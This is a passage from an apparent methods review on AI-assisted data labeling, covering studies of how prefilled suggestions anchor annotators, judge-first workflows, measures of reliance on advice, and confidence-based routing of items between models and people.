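The median clinician left 17% of the wrong labels unchanged, though one left 8% and another 58%. The one who left 58% had been more accurate than average in the first stage, so a lack of skill doesn't explain the difference. Some wrong labels were convincing at a glance. For example, ten clinicians accepted "persistence", which means mental perseverance, for a patient with a persistent cough.

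Five clinicians also saw marks on text that was not a medical term, such as the word "sister", and kept 33% of these marks on average. No clinician in the other groups marked "sister" or the other examples that Levy and colleagues give, so the suggestions probably caused most of these errors.

The more serious problem was with terms that had no suggestion. Clinicians with prefilled marks found a median of 58% of these terms, compared with 74% for those without prefilled marks. That comparison is weak because the unassisted group had only three people, but the clinicians' own earlier results support it. In the first stage, all of them had annotated similar terms without prefilled marks. Those who then received prefilled marks found 12% fewer on average, while the others found 4% more.

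The clinicians did not notice this. All those with prefilled marks believed the marks had made the remaining terms easier to find. One wrote about double-checking for unmarked parts, although the share of remaining terms that this person found had fallen from 63% to 37%.

The drop was largest for compound terms such as "RV thrombus", a blood clot in the right ventricle of the heart. Every clinician who worked without prefilled marks tagged the whole phrase, compared with only 46% of those who had them. The software probably suggested only "thrombus", and clinicians may have assumed the phrase was already fully tagged.

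Prefilled marks still increased the total number of terms the clinicians found. When the software suggested a term correctly, assisted clinicians marked it nearly every time, while unassisted clinicians marked 89% of the same terms. This gain of about 10 points applied to three-quarters of the terms, so it outweighed the loss of 16 points on the terms the software missed. At these rates, prefilled marks would reduce the total only if they covered less than about 62% of the terms. But because assisted clinicians missed more of the terms that the software also missed, a model trained on their notes will learn to leave those terms unmarked.

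Suggestions saved clinicians little time. They took a median of 5 seconds to choose a label when the suggested label was right, compared with 7 seconds without a suggestion. When the suggested label was wrong, they took about 5 seconds longer than people starting from scratch. With 85% of the labels right, the net saving was roughly one second per suggested term. *AnnoABSA* (2026), a paper on a tool for labeling opinions in text, reports a larger saving. Across eight pairs of measurements, AI suggestions cut the time per example from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds.

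### Yes-or-no checks on boxes in images

People usually train a program to find objects in images by drawing a box around each object in thousands of pictures. *We don't need no bounding-boxes* (Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues, 2016) replaced the drawing with yes-or-no checks. A detector proposed one box for each type of object in an image, and an annotator pressed 1 to accept it or 0 to reject it. The researchers retrained the detector on the accepted boxes. It then searched the remaining images again, skipping locations that overlapped heavily with a rejected box.

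A box counted as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box was at least 0.5. IoU is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

Checking a suggested box took 1.6 seconds on average, while drawing one took 26 seconds, or 42 with quality control. The annotators needed 5.8 hours to check the whole collection, compared with an estimated 33 to 53 hours to draw the boxes. The resulting detector reached 45% mean average precision (a standard score for finding and placing objects), compared with 51% for a detector trained on drawn boxes.

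Much of that saving disappeared once annotators had a faster way to draw boxes. In extreme clicking, annotators click the top, bottom, leftmost and rightmost points of an object, and software turns these into a box. *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation* (2017) compares the methods on a slightly larger version of the same image collection. The table gives detector scores for a smaller and a larger neural network.

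| Method | Time per box | Boxes with IoU above 0.5 | Detector score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no checks | 4.5 seconds | 81% | 50% and 58% |
| Extreme clicking | 7.0 seconds | 97% | 56% and 66% |
| Traditional drawing | 34.5 seconds | Used as the reference | 56% and 66% |

Each yes-or-no check took 1.6 seconds, but annotators had to make nearly three checks per box, so each box took 4.5 seconds. This was almost eight times as fast as traditional drawing but only 1.6 times as fast as extreme clicking, which also produced far fewer bad boxes. So a large time saving from reviewing suggestions may partly reflect a slow method of labeling from scratch. A project should improve that method before concluding that it needs suggestions.

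Checking proposed boxes compared better with drawing them when annotators applied a stricter standard. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) describes a much larger collection for which annotators learned to accept only boxes with an IoU above 0.7. When annotators redrew a sample of the accepted boxes without seeing the originals, the average IoU between old and new boxes was 0.77. For boxes that people had drawn by extreme clicking, it was 0.87. The accepted boxes were less precise, but detectors trained on them performed as well as detectors trained on drawn ones.

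Papadopoulos and colleagues' annotators were slightly lenient. They wrongly accepted boxes more often than they wrongly rejected them (14.8% against 8.5%), mostly when the box was close to the 0.5 limit. Both answers took one key press, so the effort of answering doesn't explain the leniency, although each "no" did bring the image back in a later round. *Aligning Object Detector Bounding Boxes with Human Preference* (2024) cites other experiments in which crowdworkers accepted boxes below the limit. Making the two answers equally easy therefore probably won't remove all undercorrection.

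### When to check, edit or draw

Whether to check a proposed box or draw a new one can depend on how likely the annotator is to accept the proposal. If a check takes *v* seconds and drawing takes *d*, checking first is faster when the annotator accepts a share of the boxes greater than *v* / *d*. The earlier break-even formula simplifies to this ratio because annotators have to draw a rejected box from scratch.

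If checking a suggested box takes 1.6 seconds, the annotator must accept 5% of the boxes for checking first to break even on time when drawing takes 34.5 seconds, and 23% when drawing takes 7 seconds. In *Learning Intelligent Dialogs for Bounding Box Annotation*, Konyushkova, Uijlings and colleagues (2017) trained a program to choose between checking and drawing for each image. Letting the program choose was faster than always checking or always drawing. The break-even calculation counts only time and ignores the bad boxes that people accept.

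Adjusting a prefilled box can be slower than drawing a new one. In *PanorAMS* (2022), crowdworkers took a median of 10.3 seconds to adjust a box that software had placed in a street scene, compared with the 7.0 seconds reported for drawing a box by extreme clicking. The comparison is rough because the street scenes were crowded. Deleting a box took only 2.4 seconds. If annotators favor the action that takes less effort, they will probably delete some boxes that they should have adjusted.

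Recent measurements of how long people take are similar. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports averages of 1.3 to 3.5 seconds for reviewing an object's type and 6.3 to 11.6 seconds for drawing or reviewing a box. Suggestions can save much more time on masks, which trace an object's exact outline, because drawing a mask by hand is slow. In *Affordance2Action* (2026), a robotics paper, reviewers spent 10.4 seconds per mask on 500 machine-made masks that covered several objects, compared with about 90 seconds for a mask drawn from scratch. They accepted 65.4% of the machine-made masks, corrected 30.2% and rejected 4.4%.

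Few of these savings were measured in controlled experiments. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a critical review of research on correcting masks, examines a study of MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images. That study timed people with and without the model, but it had few participants and they all worked in the same order, so practice may account for some of the saving.

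### Asking what is missing

An annotator who only accepts or rejects proposals can't add an object that the machine missed. If an image collection contains 100 objects and the detector proposes 85 of them, even perfect reviewers will finish with 85, although all their answers are correct. Papadopoulos and colleagues deliberately kept to one box per type of object in each image to avoid asking about others, so a picture of three dogs ended up with at most one marked dog.

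The clinicians in Levy and colleagues' study could add terms themselves, but they still missed more terms when shown suggestions than when labeling from scratch. The suggestions gave them a series of small tasks with a clear end, while nothing on the screen showed how many terms they had yet to find.

Annotators checked for omissions separately when building the data for *SAM 3* (2025), a Meta model that outlines every object matching a phrase. They first accepted or rejected each proposed mask, then checked whether the masks covered every matching object in the image. Images that failed the second check went to a correction stage, where people added, removed or edited masks. This let annotators report a missing object without having to draw it, a separation that Beck and colleagues recommend. Reviewers in *Affordance2Action* also judged the masks they were shown and counted missed regions.

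Meta later trained AI models on the human answers to both questions and used them to do much of the checking, which roughly doubled the speed of the process. If the human reviewers were too lenient, these models may have learned to be lenient too. For the most carefully annotated part of its test set, Meta sensibly had three people annotate each phrase from scratch without seeing SAM 3's output, although they used an older version of the software to draw the masks. Errors that reviewers had let through in the training data therefore could not directly make SAM 3 look better on these images.

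### Two conflicting candidates

Another option is to show the reviewer two suggestions that disagree. *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) used this method to transcribe French medical directories from 1887 to 1906. Two language models from different companies read each entry. If they agreed on a field, such as a doctor's name or address, the system accepted it automatically. If they disagreed, a reviewer saw the page, both readings with the differing characters highlighted, and a box for entering a correction. A second pair of models and a second reviewer repeated the process, and a final reviewer settled any remaining differences.

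In a test on one page with 380 fields, the four models got between 4.4% and 14.1% of words wrong. After the first two reviewers dealt with 70 and 100 disputed fields, the error rates were 3.0% and 0.8%. The final reviewer lowered the rate to 0.3%.

Yi argues that conflicting candidates reduce anchoring because the reviewer doesn't face a single suggestion to accept or reject. It is reasonable to expect some benefit, because when two readings differ, at least one must be wrong, so the reviewer knows there is a problem and can't approve everything. But the study had no group that saw only one candidate and no comparison with ordinary manual annotation, so we can't tell from the low error rate whether the display reduced anchoring.

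One of the two remaining errors shows how the method can fail. The directory printed the name "Taibout" with a hyphen at a line break. One pair of models agreed on "Taitbout", so no reviewer saw the field. The other pair proposed "Taitbout" and "Taihout", and the reviewer chose the first. The effort argument predicts this mistake if picking a candidate takes less work than typing a third answer. The highlighting may also draw attention to the characters where the models differ and away from errors they share.

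The first stage of Levy and colleagues' study provides the closest experimental evidence. After marking a term, some clinicians saw a list of ten possible labels, and for some terms the researchers had removed the right one. On those terms, clinicians with the incomplete list found the right label 53% of the time, compared with 76% for those with no list or a complete one. Some chose a near match, such as "ultrasonography" for "echo", when a search would have found "echocardiogram". The groups had only five to seven people each, but the result suggests that offering several candidates does little to prevent anchoring when all of them are wrong.

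To test Yi's claim directly, researchers would randomly show reviewers one candidate, both or neither for the same disputed fields. They would need to score fields where one candidate is right separately from fields where both are wrong, because seeing candidates could help reviewers with the first kind and hurt them with the second.

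## Recording a judgment before the suggestion is revealed

In a judge-first workflow, annotators answer before they see the machine's suggestion. The software locks their initial label or number, then reveals the machine's. They can then keep or revise their answer, and the software stores the first answer, the final answer and the suggestion. Reviewers who choose between two conflicting candidates, by contrast, see both before they have an answer of their own.

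In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) used this procedure with 377 people in the United States, who each judged 160 photographs of faces. For each face, participants moved a slider to show how likely they thought the person was to be over 21. A pop-up then gave an AI recommendation, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could move the slider again before submitting a final answer. The experiment produced 60,252 usable pairs of answers.

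People who know that a suggestion is coming may not try very hard on their first answer. To counter this, Kovach and colleagues paid a bonus that depended on one randomly chosen answer, which was equally likely to be a first or a final one. Their slider also had no starting value, so nobody could submit a default. An annotation project could get a similar effect without bonuses by showing no suggestion on some items, so that annotators never know whether their first answer will be final.

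Annotators label each item before they see the suggestion for it, so that suggestion can't have influenced the label. The label serves as an unassisted control from the same person on the same item. The workflow also lets a project measure how each person responds to suggestions.

Suggestions on earlier items could still affect later first answers. In the face experiment, the AI was right 76.3% of the time, while people's first answers were right 61.8% of the time. Participants who picked up the AI's way of judging faces should therefore have improved over the 160 rounds, but Kovach and colleagues found no such improvement. The result could differ in a longer job, or in one where suggestions help annotators learn a complicated set of labels.

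### How far people move

When the answers are numbers, a common measure of the response is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (suggestion − first answer)

If someone first answers 60, sees a suggestion of 80 and changes the answer to 70, the weight is 0.5 because the answer moved half the distance to the suggestion. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the suggestion, and 1 means they adopted it. The measure is unreliable when the first answer is close to the suggestion. Someone who starts at 79, sees 80 and ends at 82 gets a weight of 3, so a project should leave such items out.

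A large weight isn't necessarily a sign of anchoring, because a reliable suggestion deserves one. If the person's errors are unrelated to the machine's and neither tends to err in one direction, the most accurate combination of the two answers uses

ideal weight = *P*² / (*P*² + *M*²)

where *P* is the typical (root-mean-square) size of the person's errors and *M* that of the machine's. If the machine's errors are half as large as the person's, the ideal weight is 0.8, and someone who moves halfway is making too little use of the suggestion. If they are twice as large, the ideal weight is 0.2, and moving halfway is too much. A project can estimate both error sizes from items with gold labels.

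An average weight of 0.5 can mean that everyone moves halfway to the suggestion, or that half the annotators adopt every suggestion and the other half ignore them all. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, found such a split among 372 Danish primary care physicians. Each physician read six fictional cases of a suspected urinary tract infection and estimated the probability of infection, then saw a positive or negative test result and estimated it again. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see results from either a dipstick, the familiar urine test, or a hypothetical AI tool. They told both groups that the result would be positive for 80% of infected patients and negative for 60% of uninfected ones.

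These figures determine how much a physician should change an estimate. Under Bayes' rule, someone who starts at 50% should go up to 67% after a positive result and down to 25% after a negative one. The change should be the same whether the result comes from a dipstick or an AI, but the physicians moved by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and only about 11 after an AI result. Much of the gap came from physicians who hardly moved. In the AI group, 34% changed their estimate by less than three points in most cases, compared with 7% in the dipstick group.

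The physicians who used the AI tool treated its positive and negative results as equally informative, although a negative result should have influenced them more. They didn't make this mistake with the dipstick. As a result, physicians prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after an equally reliable negative dipstick result.

Since both groups committed to a first estimate, commitment alone can't explain why the AI group moved less. The researchers also needed no gold labels, because they had set the reliability of the result themselves. An annotation project would first have to estimate how reliable its suggestions are.

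### Switches toward right and wrong answers

When the answers are categories, researchers measure the share of cases in which people drop their first answer and adopt the machine's, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* calls the "switch fraction". A project with gold labels should calculate this share separately for right and wrong suggestions.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians each answer 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. After each question, the physicians saw the answer and citations from a language model that searches medical texts. They judged whether each source supported the model's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts allow a full breakdown of the 736 decisions.

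| Physician's first answer | Model's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

Physicians who were wrong switched to the model's right answer in 64% of cases (110 of 171). Those who were right gave up their answer after seeing a wrong suggestion in 35% of cases (17 of 48). The combined switch rate of 58% would not show that physicians could partly tell good suggestions from bad.

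When physicians thought that at least one cited source supported the model's wrong answer, they gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. They also accepted the model's right answers more often when they saw support (77% compared with 34%). Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random, so some of these differences may come from how plausible the answers were.

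In the first row, six final answers were wrong even though the physician and the model had both been right. The model's answer is very unlikely to have caused these changes. People sometimes change their minds when they get a second look, so a careful project would also offer a second look without a suggestion on some items and subtract the changes they make there.

### Experiments that vary the order

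All participants in these three studies answered before seeing the suggestion, so the studies can't show whether this order leads to better labels than showing the suggestion from the start. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's estimates from the start, with a red triangle beside each finding that the AI rated at least 60% likely. The other eight diagnosed the whole image before clicking a button to reveal the same information, and could then revise their diagnoses. The two groups had similar levels of experience.

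| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Reported findings that the AI flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Reported findings that the AI did not flag | 7% | 8% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which radiologists found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

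The best evidence of anchoring comes from findings close to the 60% threshold. Radiologists who saw the AI's suggestions at once reported 48% of the findings rated just above the threshold and 20% of those just below it, a jump of 28 percentage points for a tiny difference in the AI's estimate. In the other group, the jump was 15 points. Since that group hardly revised its diagnoses, most of its jump must come from real differences between the findings. The 13-point difference between the two jumps is a reasonable estimate of how much the triangles influenced the radiologists who saw them early.

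This influence was mostly on less serious findings. For flagged findings that would need immediate care, the two groups differed by only 2 points (67% and 65%), compared with 11 points for the rest (76% and 65%). Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have worked harder on the critical ones.

Overall accuracy barely differed between the groups, but it was a weak measure here. Only 7% of the findings were present, so someone who reported nothing would have scored 93%. The reference was also uncertain, because it came from a majority vote among radiologists who often disagreed.

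Both groups spent about 190 seconds per image on average, although the researchers had expected the extra step to take longer. But times varied so much from person to person that the study could have missed a difference of more than a minute. The radiologists who diagnosed first felt less strongly that the AI had sped up their work, giving an average rating of 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group.

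Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think before they follow a suggestion, one of which was answering first. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI, right on 75% of the questions, suggested which ingredient to replace. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to request it, or wait 30 seconds for it. A further group had no AI. Each participant tried two of the study's designs, in separate blocks of questions.

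When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient 8% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, 27% with the three designs that encouraged thought, and 49% without any AI. The designs therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. They did not differ significantly, and the main figures combine them, so the study gives no reliable estimate of the effect of answering first on its own.

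Across all questions, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with these designs and 56% when they saw the suggestion immediately. Since the totals are so close, the designs must have lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points when the AI was right.

Both experiments suggest that delaying the suggestion helps people when the machine is wrong and hurts them when it is right. At the rates Buçinca and colleagues measured, showing the suggestion immediately produces more correct answers if the machine is right more than about 79% of the time. For the radiologists' clear-cut findings, the threshold is about 67%. Both figures are rough, especially the second, which depends on differences of 2 and 4 points between small groups. A project might still prefer to delay suggestions from a machine that exceeds these thresholds, because a majority vote is less likely to remove errors that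 annotators share with the machine.

Fogliato and colleagues report that earlier experiments with laypeople gave mixed results. Green and Chen found that answering first slightly improved predictions, while Fogliato, working with other colleagues, detected neither anchoring nor a difference in performance. There is reasonable evidence that the order matters, but only weak evidence that answering first makes the finished labels more accurate.

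Users' dislike of these designs is also a practical problem. Participants in the meal experiment found the designs that encouraged thought more complex than seeing the suggestion at once. Across all the designs, participants handled wrong suggestions best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefits were also uneven. Among people who enjoy demanding mental work, the share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, within the margin of error. Annotators who dislike a workflow may rush their first answers, and a 15-minute experiment can't show how common this would become over months of work.

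### Holding on to the first answer

The veterinary radiologists who diagnosed before seeing the AI's flags revised only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their diagnosis about 5% of the time. Their revisions raised the share of flagged findings they reported by about 4 points, from roughly 61% to 65%. The group that saw the flags from the start reported 71%. If the two groups would otherwise have performed alike, the flags had more than twice as much influence when shown before the diagnosis.

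This resistance can help when the machine is wrong, but it also leads people to reject good suggestions. In the skin study, physicians failed to adopt the model's right answer 61 times and gave up a right answer for a wrong one 17 times. If they had copied the model on every question, they would have been right 87.5% of the time instead of 82.6%.

In the face experiment, accuracy rose by 4.4 points after people saw the AI's recommendations, although copying the AI would have raised it by 14.5. Telling half the participants how accurate the AI was made no meaningful difference to how much they changed their estimates. People changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a confident answer. Among those who had put the chance that someone was over 21 at 10% or less, the average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8% when the AI recommended "over", but most estimates stayed below 50%.

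Answering first explains only part of this caution. Many people give a machine's advice too little weight, as other research with radiologists has found. Isolating the effect of commitment requires comparing the two orders, and the comparison with radiologists was small. Fogliato and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for that effect. Someone who has finished an image has to reopen the case to consider the AI's output, and people are generally reluctant to reverse a decision.

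One possible remedy is to make annotators examine the suggestion before they decide whether to keep their answer. The physicians in the skin study had to judge the model's sources first, and they adopted most of its right answers. The radiologists' task was too different for us to attribute the whole contrast between the groups to this step. Researchers could easily test its effect by randomly assigning some annotators to judge the evidence for a suggestion and letting others go straight to the revision.

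Another option is to have a second person see both answers and make the revision. That person has no earlier decision to defend but may still favor one source over the other.

### Two annotation projects from 2026

In *WhoSaidIt*, a project by the language-learning company Duolingo, a second person does part of the revision. One trained annotator per language labels short texts unaided, marking attributes such as the speaker's age group or diet. A senior expert then audits random items and reviews selected ones where the model and the annotator disagree. The expert keeps the annotator's label unless there is clear evidence against it.

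The project also shows why an independent first answer may not be enough. In a set of texts chosen to include many disagreements, the original annotators had often missed about half of those to which an attribute applied, and a model found some of the ones they missed. The omission rate in the whole collection was probably lower. Some apparent omissions may reflect guidelines that the team revised after the original labeling.

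In *SCIPATHS* (Chamoun, Chi and colleagues, 2026), machine-learning researchers broke down a scientific contribution, such as a new dataset, into the earlier contributions that had made it possible. This task was much slower, typically taking 45 to 60 minutes per breakdown. Annotators could use a language model, but only after reading the paper and drafting their own breakdown. They then used it to look for omissions, clarify details and improve their wording.

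In a pilot with eight papers, some annotators used a model and others did not. Agreement between pairs of annotators ranged from 69% to 78% and was similar with and without a model, so Chamoun and colleagues made model use optional in the main project. The similar agreement is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the models improved the breakdowns or which contributions they led people to add.

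Neither project compared its workflow with one where annotators see the model's output first. Their choice of workflow is reasonable given the risk of anchoring, but it doesn't show that the workflow produces better labels.

### Every item or a sample

A judge-first workflow loses most of the time that suggestions save, because annotators have to label every item from scratch before seeing the suggestion. With the invented times used earlier (10 seconds to label from scratch, 6 to check a suggestion and 8 more to fix a wrong one), ordinary review takes an average of 6.8 seconds per item if the machine is right 90% of the time. Answering first takes 10 seconds, plus perhaps 3 to consider the suggestion, about as long as the second step took in the face experiment.

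| Procedure for 10,000 items (invented) | Hours of work |
|---|---|
| Suggestions shown at once on all items | 19 |
| Judge-first on a random 1,000 items | 21 |
| Judge-first on all items | 36 |

The software could save some of the extra time by revealing the suggestion only when it differs from the annotator's first answer. Few corrections would be missed, because people rarely correct an answer that matches the suggestion. Physicians in the skin study corrected none of their 44 wrong answers on cases where the model was also wrong. If 80% of first answers match the suggestion, judge-first labeling of all 10,000 items would take about 29 hours instead of 36.

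Recording first answers on a random sample of items is enough to measure the influence of suggestions, because those answers can serve as unassisted controls. The second answers show how well each annotator tells right suggestions from wrong ones, which an unassisted control can't do. But estimating switch rates takes a lot of data. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 items, annotators are right and the machine is wrong on 50. If they switch to the wrong answer on 30% of these, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points for the whole team, and far too large to judge any one person. As in other two-step studies, the rates will probably understate how often people follow wrong suggestions on the ordinary screen.

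If annotators answer first on only a sample, the other 9,000 labels are still open to anchoring. Answering first on every item makes more sense when the project needs independent answers, such as for a test set that will score the model that made the suggestions, or for a subjective task where disagreement is part of the result. In these cases, the first answer should usually be used as the label. Answering first on every item also makes sense when checking a suggestion takes almost as long as labeling from scratch, because the suggestions save little time anyway.

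Buçinca and colleagues propose a middle option, forcing people to think only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision most, given the AI's uncertainty and the person's motivation. This would concentrate the extra work where suggestions do the most harm, if the project can predict those cases. Items chosen this way are not typical of the rest, so the project would still need a random sample to estimate how much suggestions influence its labels overall.

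## Showing suggestions only on items chosen by the model's confidence

The model's own confidence is the easiest guide to which suggestions are likely to be wrong. Suppose a model gives one comment a 97% probability of being hateful and another 55%. If those probabilities are reliable, the label "hateful" is almost certainly right for the first comment but only slightly more likely to be right than wrong for the second. Projects use this difference in four ways, which people often confuse.

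| Policy | Confident items | Uncertain items |
|---|---|---|
| Show suggestions on uncertain items only | A person labels without a suggestion | A person labels with a suggestion |
| Show suggestions on confident items only | A person labels with a suggestion | A person labels without a suggestion |
| Send uncertain items to people without suggestions | Not specified | A person labels without a suggestion |
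| Accept confident labels automatically | The model's label stands | Not specified |

In either form of selective display, a person still labels every item. Automatic acceptance removes people from the high-confidence items, so nobody can be anchored on them, but the model's wrong labels there go uncorrected. Many projects accept the high-confidence labels and send the remaining items to people, which is known as routing. These projects still have to decide whether to show those people the model's labels.

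### Whether the score matches the error rate

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Of all the labels a model gives with 90% confidence, 90% should be correct. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts items into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of items in the bin × |accuracy − average confidence|)

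For example, a model might label 600 items with 95% confidence and get 85% of them right, and label another 400 with 60% confidence and get 60% right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10, or 0.06.

Projects can get a confidence score by reading the model's probabilities for each possible answer, by asking the model to state its confidence, or by running it several times and comparing the answers. *CoAnnotating*, a 2023 paper on dividing work between people and language models, measures how much the answers vary between runs, because a model's stated confidence may be unreliable. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common verdict as the confidence score.

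These scores are much more trustworthy from some current models than from others. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested 19 language models, which stated their confidence in words, and several "decision models", which return a probability for every label. The table shows medians over 15 tasks, such as judging politeness or detecting misinformation. Jev is a commercial decision model.

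| Model | Calibration error | Items labeled with at least 90% confidence | Accuracy on those items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 26% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 19% | 95% |
| Jev | 0.157 | 38% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.189 | 74% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 76% | 74% |

Accepting all of GPT-5.6 Sol's labels at 90% confidence would save people about three-quarters of the work on a typical task, but about a quarter of the accepted labels would be wrong. Claude Fable 5.1's accepted labels would be much more accurate, but would leave people about four-fifths of the work. Some of these errors may be disputable, since each item had a single reference label and trained annotators disagree on many such tasks.

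Miscalibration is fairly easy to repair. If gold labels show that a model is right on 80% of the items it labels with 95% confidence, the project can treat 95% as 80%. But a calibrated score can still be useless for choosing items. If 30% of comments are hateful, a model that gives every comment a 30% probability of being hateful is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish one comment from another. Ibrahim and Zaki found something close to this in a small open model. Its calibration error was lower than Jev's, but its confidence was almost no help in identifying which of its labels were right.

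### The case against each kind of suggestion

Uncertain suggestions are wrong more often than confident ones. On the 280 sentences where Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of unassisted raters. In the invented example at the start, suggestions had to be right 62.5% of the time to improve overall accuracy, and many uncertain ones will fall below a threshold like that.

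Confident suggestions are usually right, but people put less work into checking them. In an experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely uncertain.

So to choose between the two display policies, a project needs to know how accurate annotators are at each level of the model's confidence when they see its suggestion, not just how accurate the model is.

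### V(x), the accuracy of a person who sees the probability

Agarwal and colleagues turn this into a model for tasks with two possible labels, such as true and false. The AI gives a calibrated probability *x* that a statement is true, and V(*x*) is the probability that a person who sees *x* classifies the statement correctly. Without a person, the best policy is to label the statement true if *x* is above one half and false otherwise, which is right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). Automation therefore does better wherever

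V(*x*) < max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

Someone who used the probability perfectly would never fall below that line, because they could always copy the AI and overrule it only when they knew better. If V(*x*) is below it, people are overruling the AI too often or on the wrong items.

In the first stage of the experiment, in July 2024, 1,501 people in the United States each judged 30 statements from Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. They saw a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose raw scores the researchers had calibrated against the known answers. GPT-4o had no internet access, but participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance at $20 that rose with their accuracy.

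Overall, participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. But that similarity hides large differences between confident and uncertain items. Two statements show them:

- At *x* = 0.50, participants were right 62% of the time and automation would be right 50% of the time, so a person should decide.
- At *x* = 0.81, participants were right about 79% of the time and automation would be right 81% of the time, so the AI's label should stand.

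Automation did better when the AI's score was below 0.33 or above 0.69. On those items, participants would have done better by following the AI more, so the main problem was overcorrection rather than anchoring. The researchers attribute most of this to participants' overconfidence in their own information. Of the statements participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for correcting their distrust of the AI.

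### What a convex V implies

The same function, V, can be used to decide whether to show people the AI's probability on the items they label. V is convex if its graph bends upward, so that the average of V at two probabilities is at least as high as V at their average. The researchers' estimate of V was approximately convex.

Suppose the model gives one statement a 24% chance of being true and another an 81% chance. People who see these figures are right about 73% and 79% of the time, or 76% on average. If the screen instead shows the average, 52.5%, for both statements, the figure is still calibrated, since about half of such statements are true, but people's accuracy drops to roughly 63%. Because V is convex, hiding a difference between items can never raise average accuracy, so showing each item's own figure is the best policy for any item that a person decides.

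How much it helps to show people the exact probability depends on how sharply V curves. People are right about 62% of the time on statements at 50% and about 67% of the time on statements at 65%, an average of 64.5%. If they see only the average probability, 57.5%, they are right about 64% of the time. V is nearly a straight line in this range, so showing the exact probability barely improves accuracy.

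V need not be convex. If a confident AI led people to stop checking, their accuracy could fall as the probability became more informative, and a vaguer signal would then work better. In a study by Dell'Acqua, more precise AI information lowered people's accuracy because they put in less effort.

The model also assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability people see, whatever other items the system shows or withholds. This is a strong assumption because people may treat a case differently if they know the AI has already handled the easy ones.

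### Five policies compared

*A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) tested the assumption in its second stage, in September 2024, with a preregistered plan for 2,000 new participants. Each participant judged eight statements under every policy. Predicted accuracy comes from the first stage. The times are averages over all statements, counting zero seconds for those the AI labeled alone.

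| Policy | What people saw | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels confident items, people see its probability on the rest | Exact probability | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 |
| AI labels confident items, people work unaided on the rest | Only the share of delegated statements that are true | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 |
| People label everything with the AI's probability | Exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 |
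| People label everything with a "stoplight" signal | One of three probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 |
| People label everything unaided | Only the overall share of true statements | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 |

When the AI labeled the items it was confident about, hiding its assessment of the others from annotators lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, well within the margin of error. It also saved four seconds per statement, mainly because the best version of that policy automates a slightly wider range of items. A project worried about anchoring could therefore withhold suggestions on the items left to annotators with almost no loss of accuracy, at least on similar tasks.

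Sending uncertain statements to people with the AI's probability raised accuracy 1.6 points above the 73.3% that fully automatic labeling would have achieved. For 1,000 statements, that means 16 more correct labels for about five and a half hours of work, or roughly 20 minutes for each extra correct label.

The predictions were good, but unaided people did better than expected, probably because the statements on which the AI was confident were also somewhat easier for people. The model had predicted unaided people's accuracy from statements on which the AI had no useful information.

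### Selective display when a person must decide

Projects that can't accept machine labels automatically, for instance because they have promised human judgments, can still choose which items to show suggestions on. The experiment didn't test selective display directly, but the stoplight results come from a similar setup. When the AI was uncertain, participants saw a probability of 57%, from which they could learn little about the individual statement.

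| AI's assessment | People unaided | People with the stoplight signal | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
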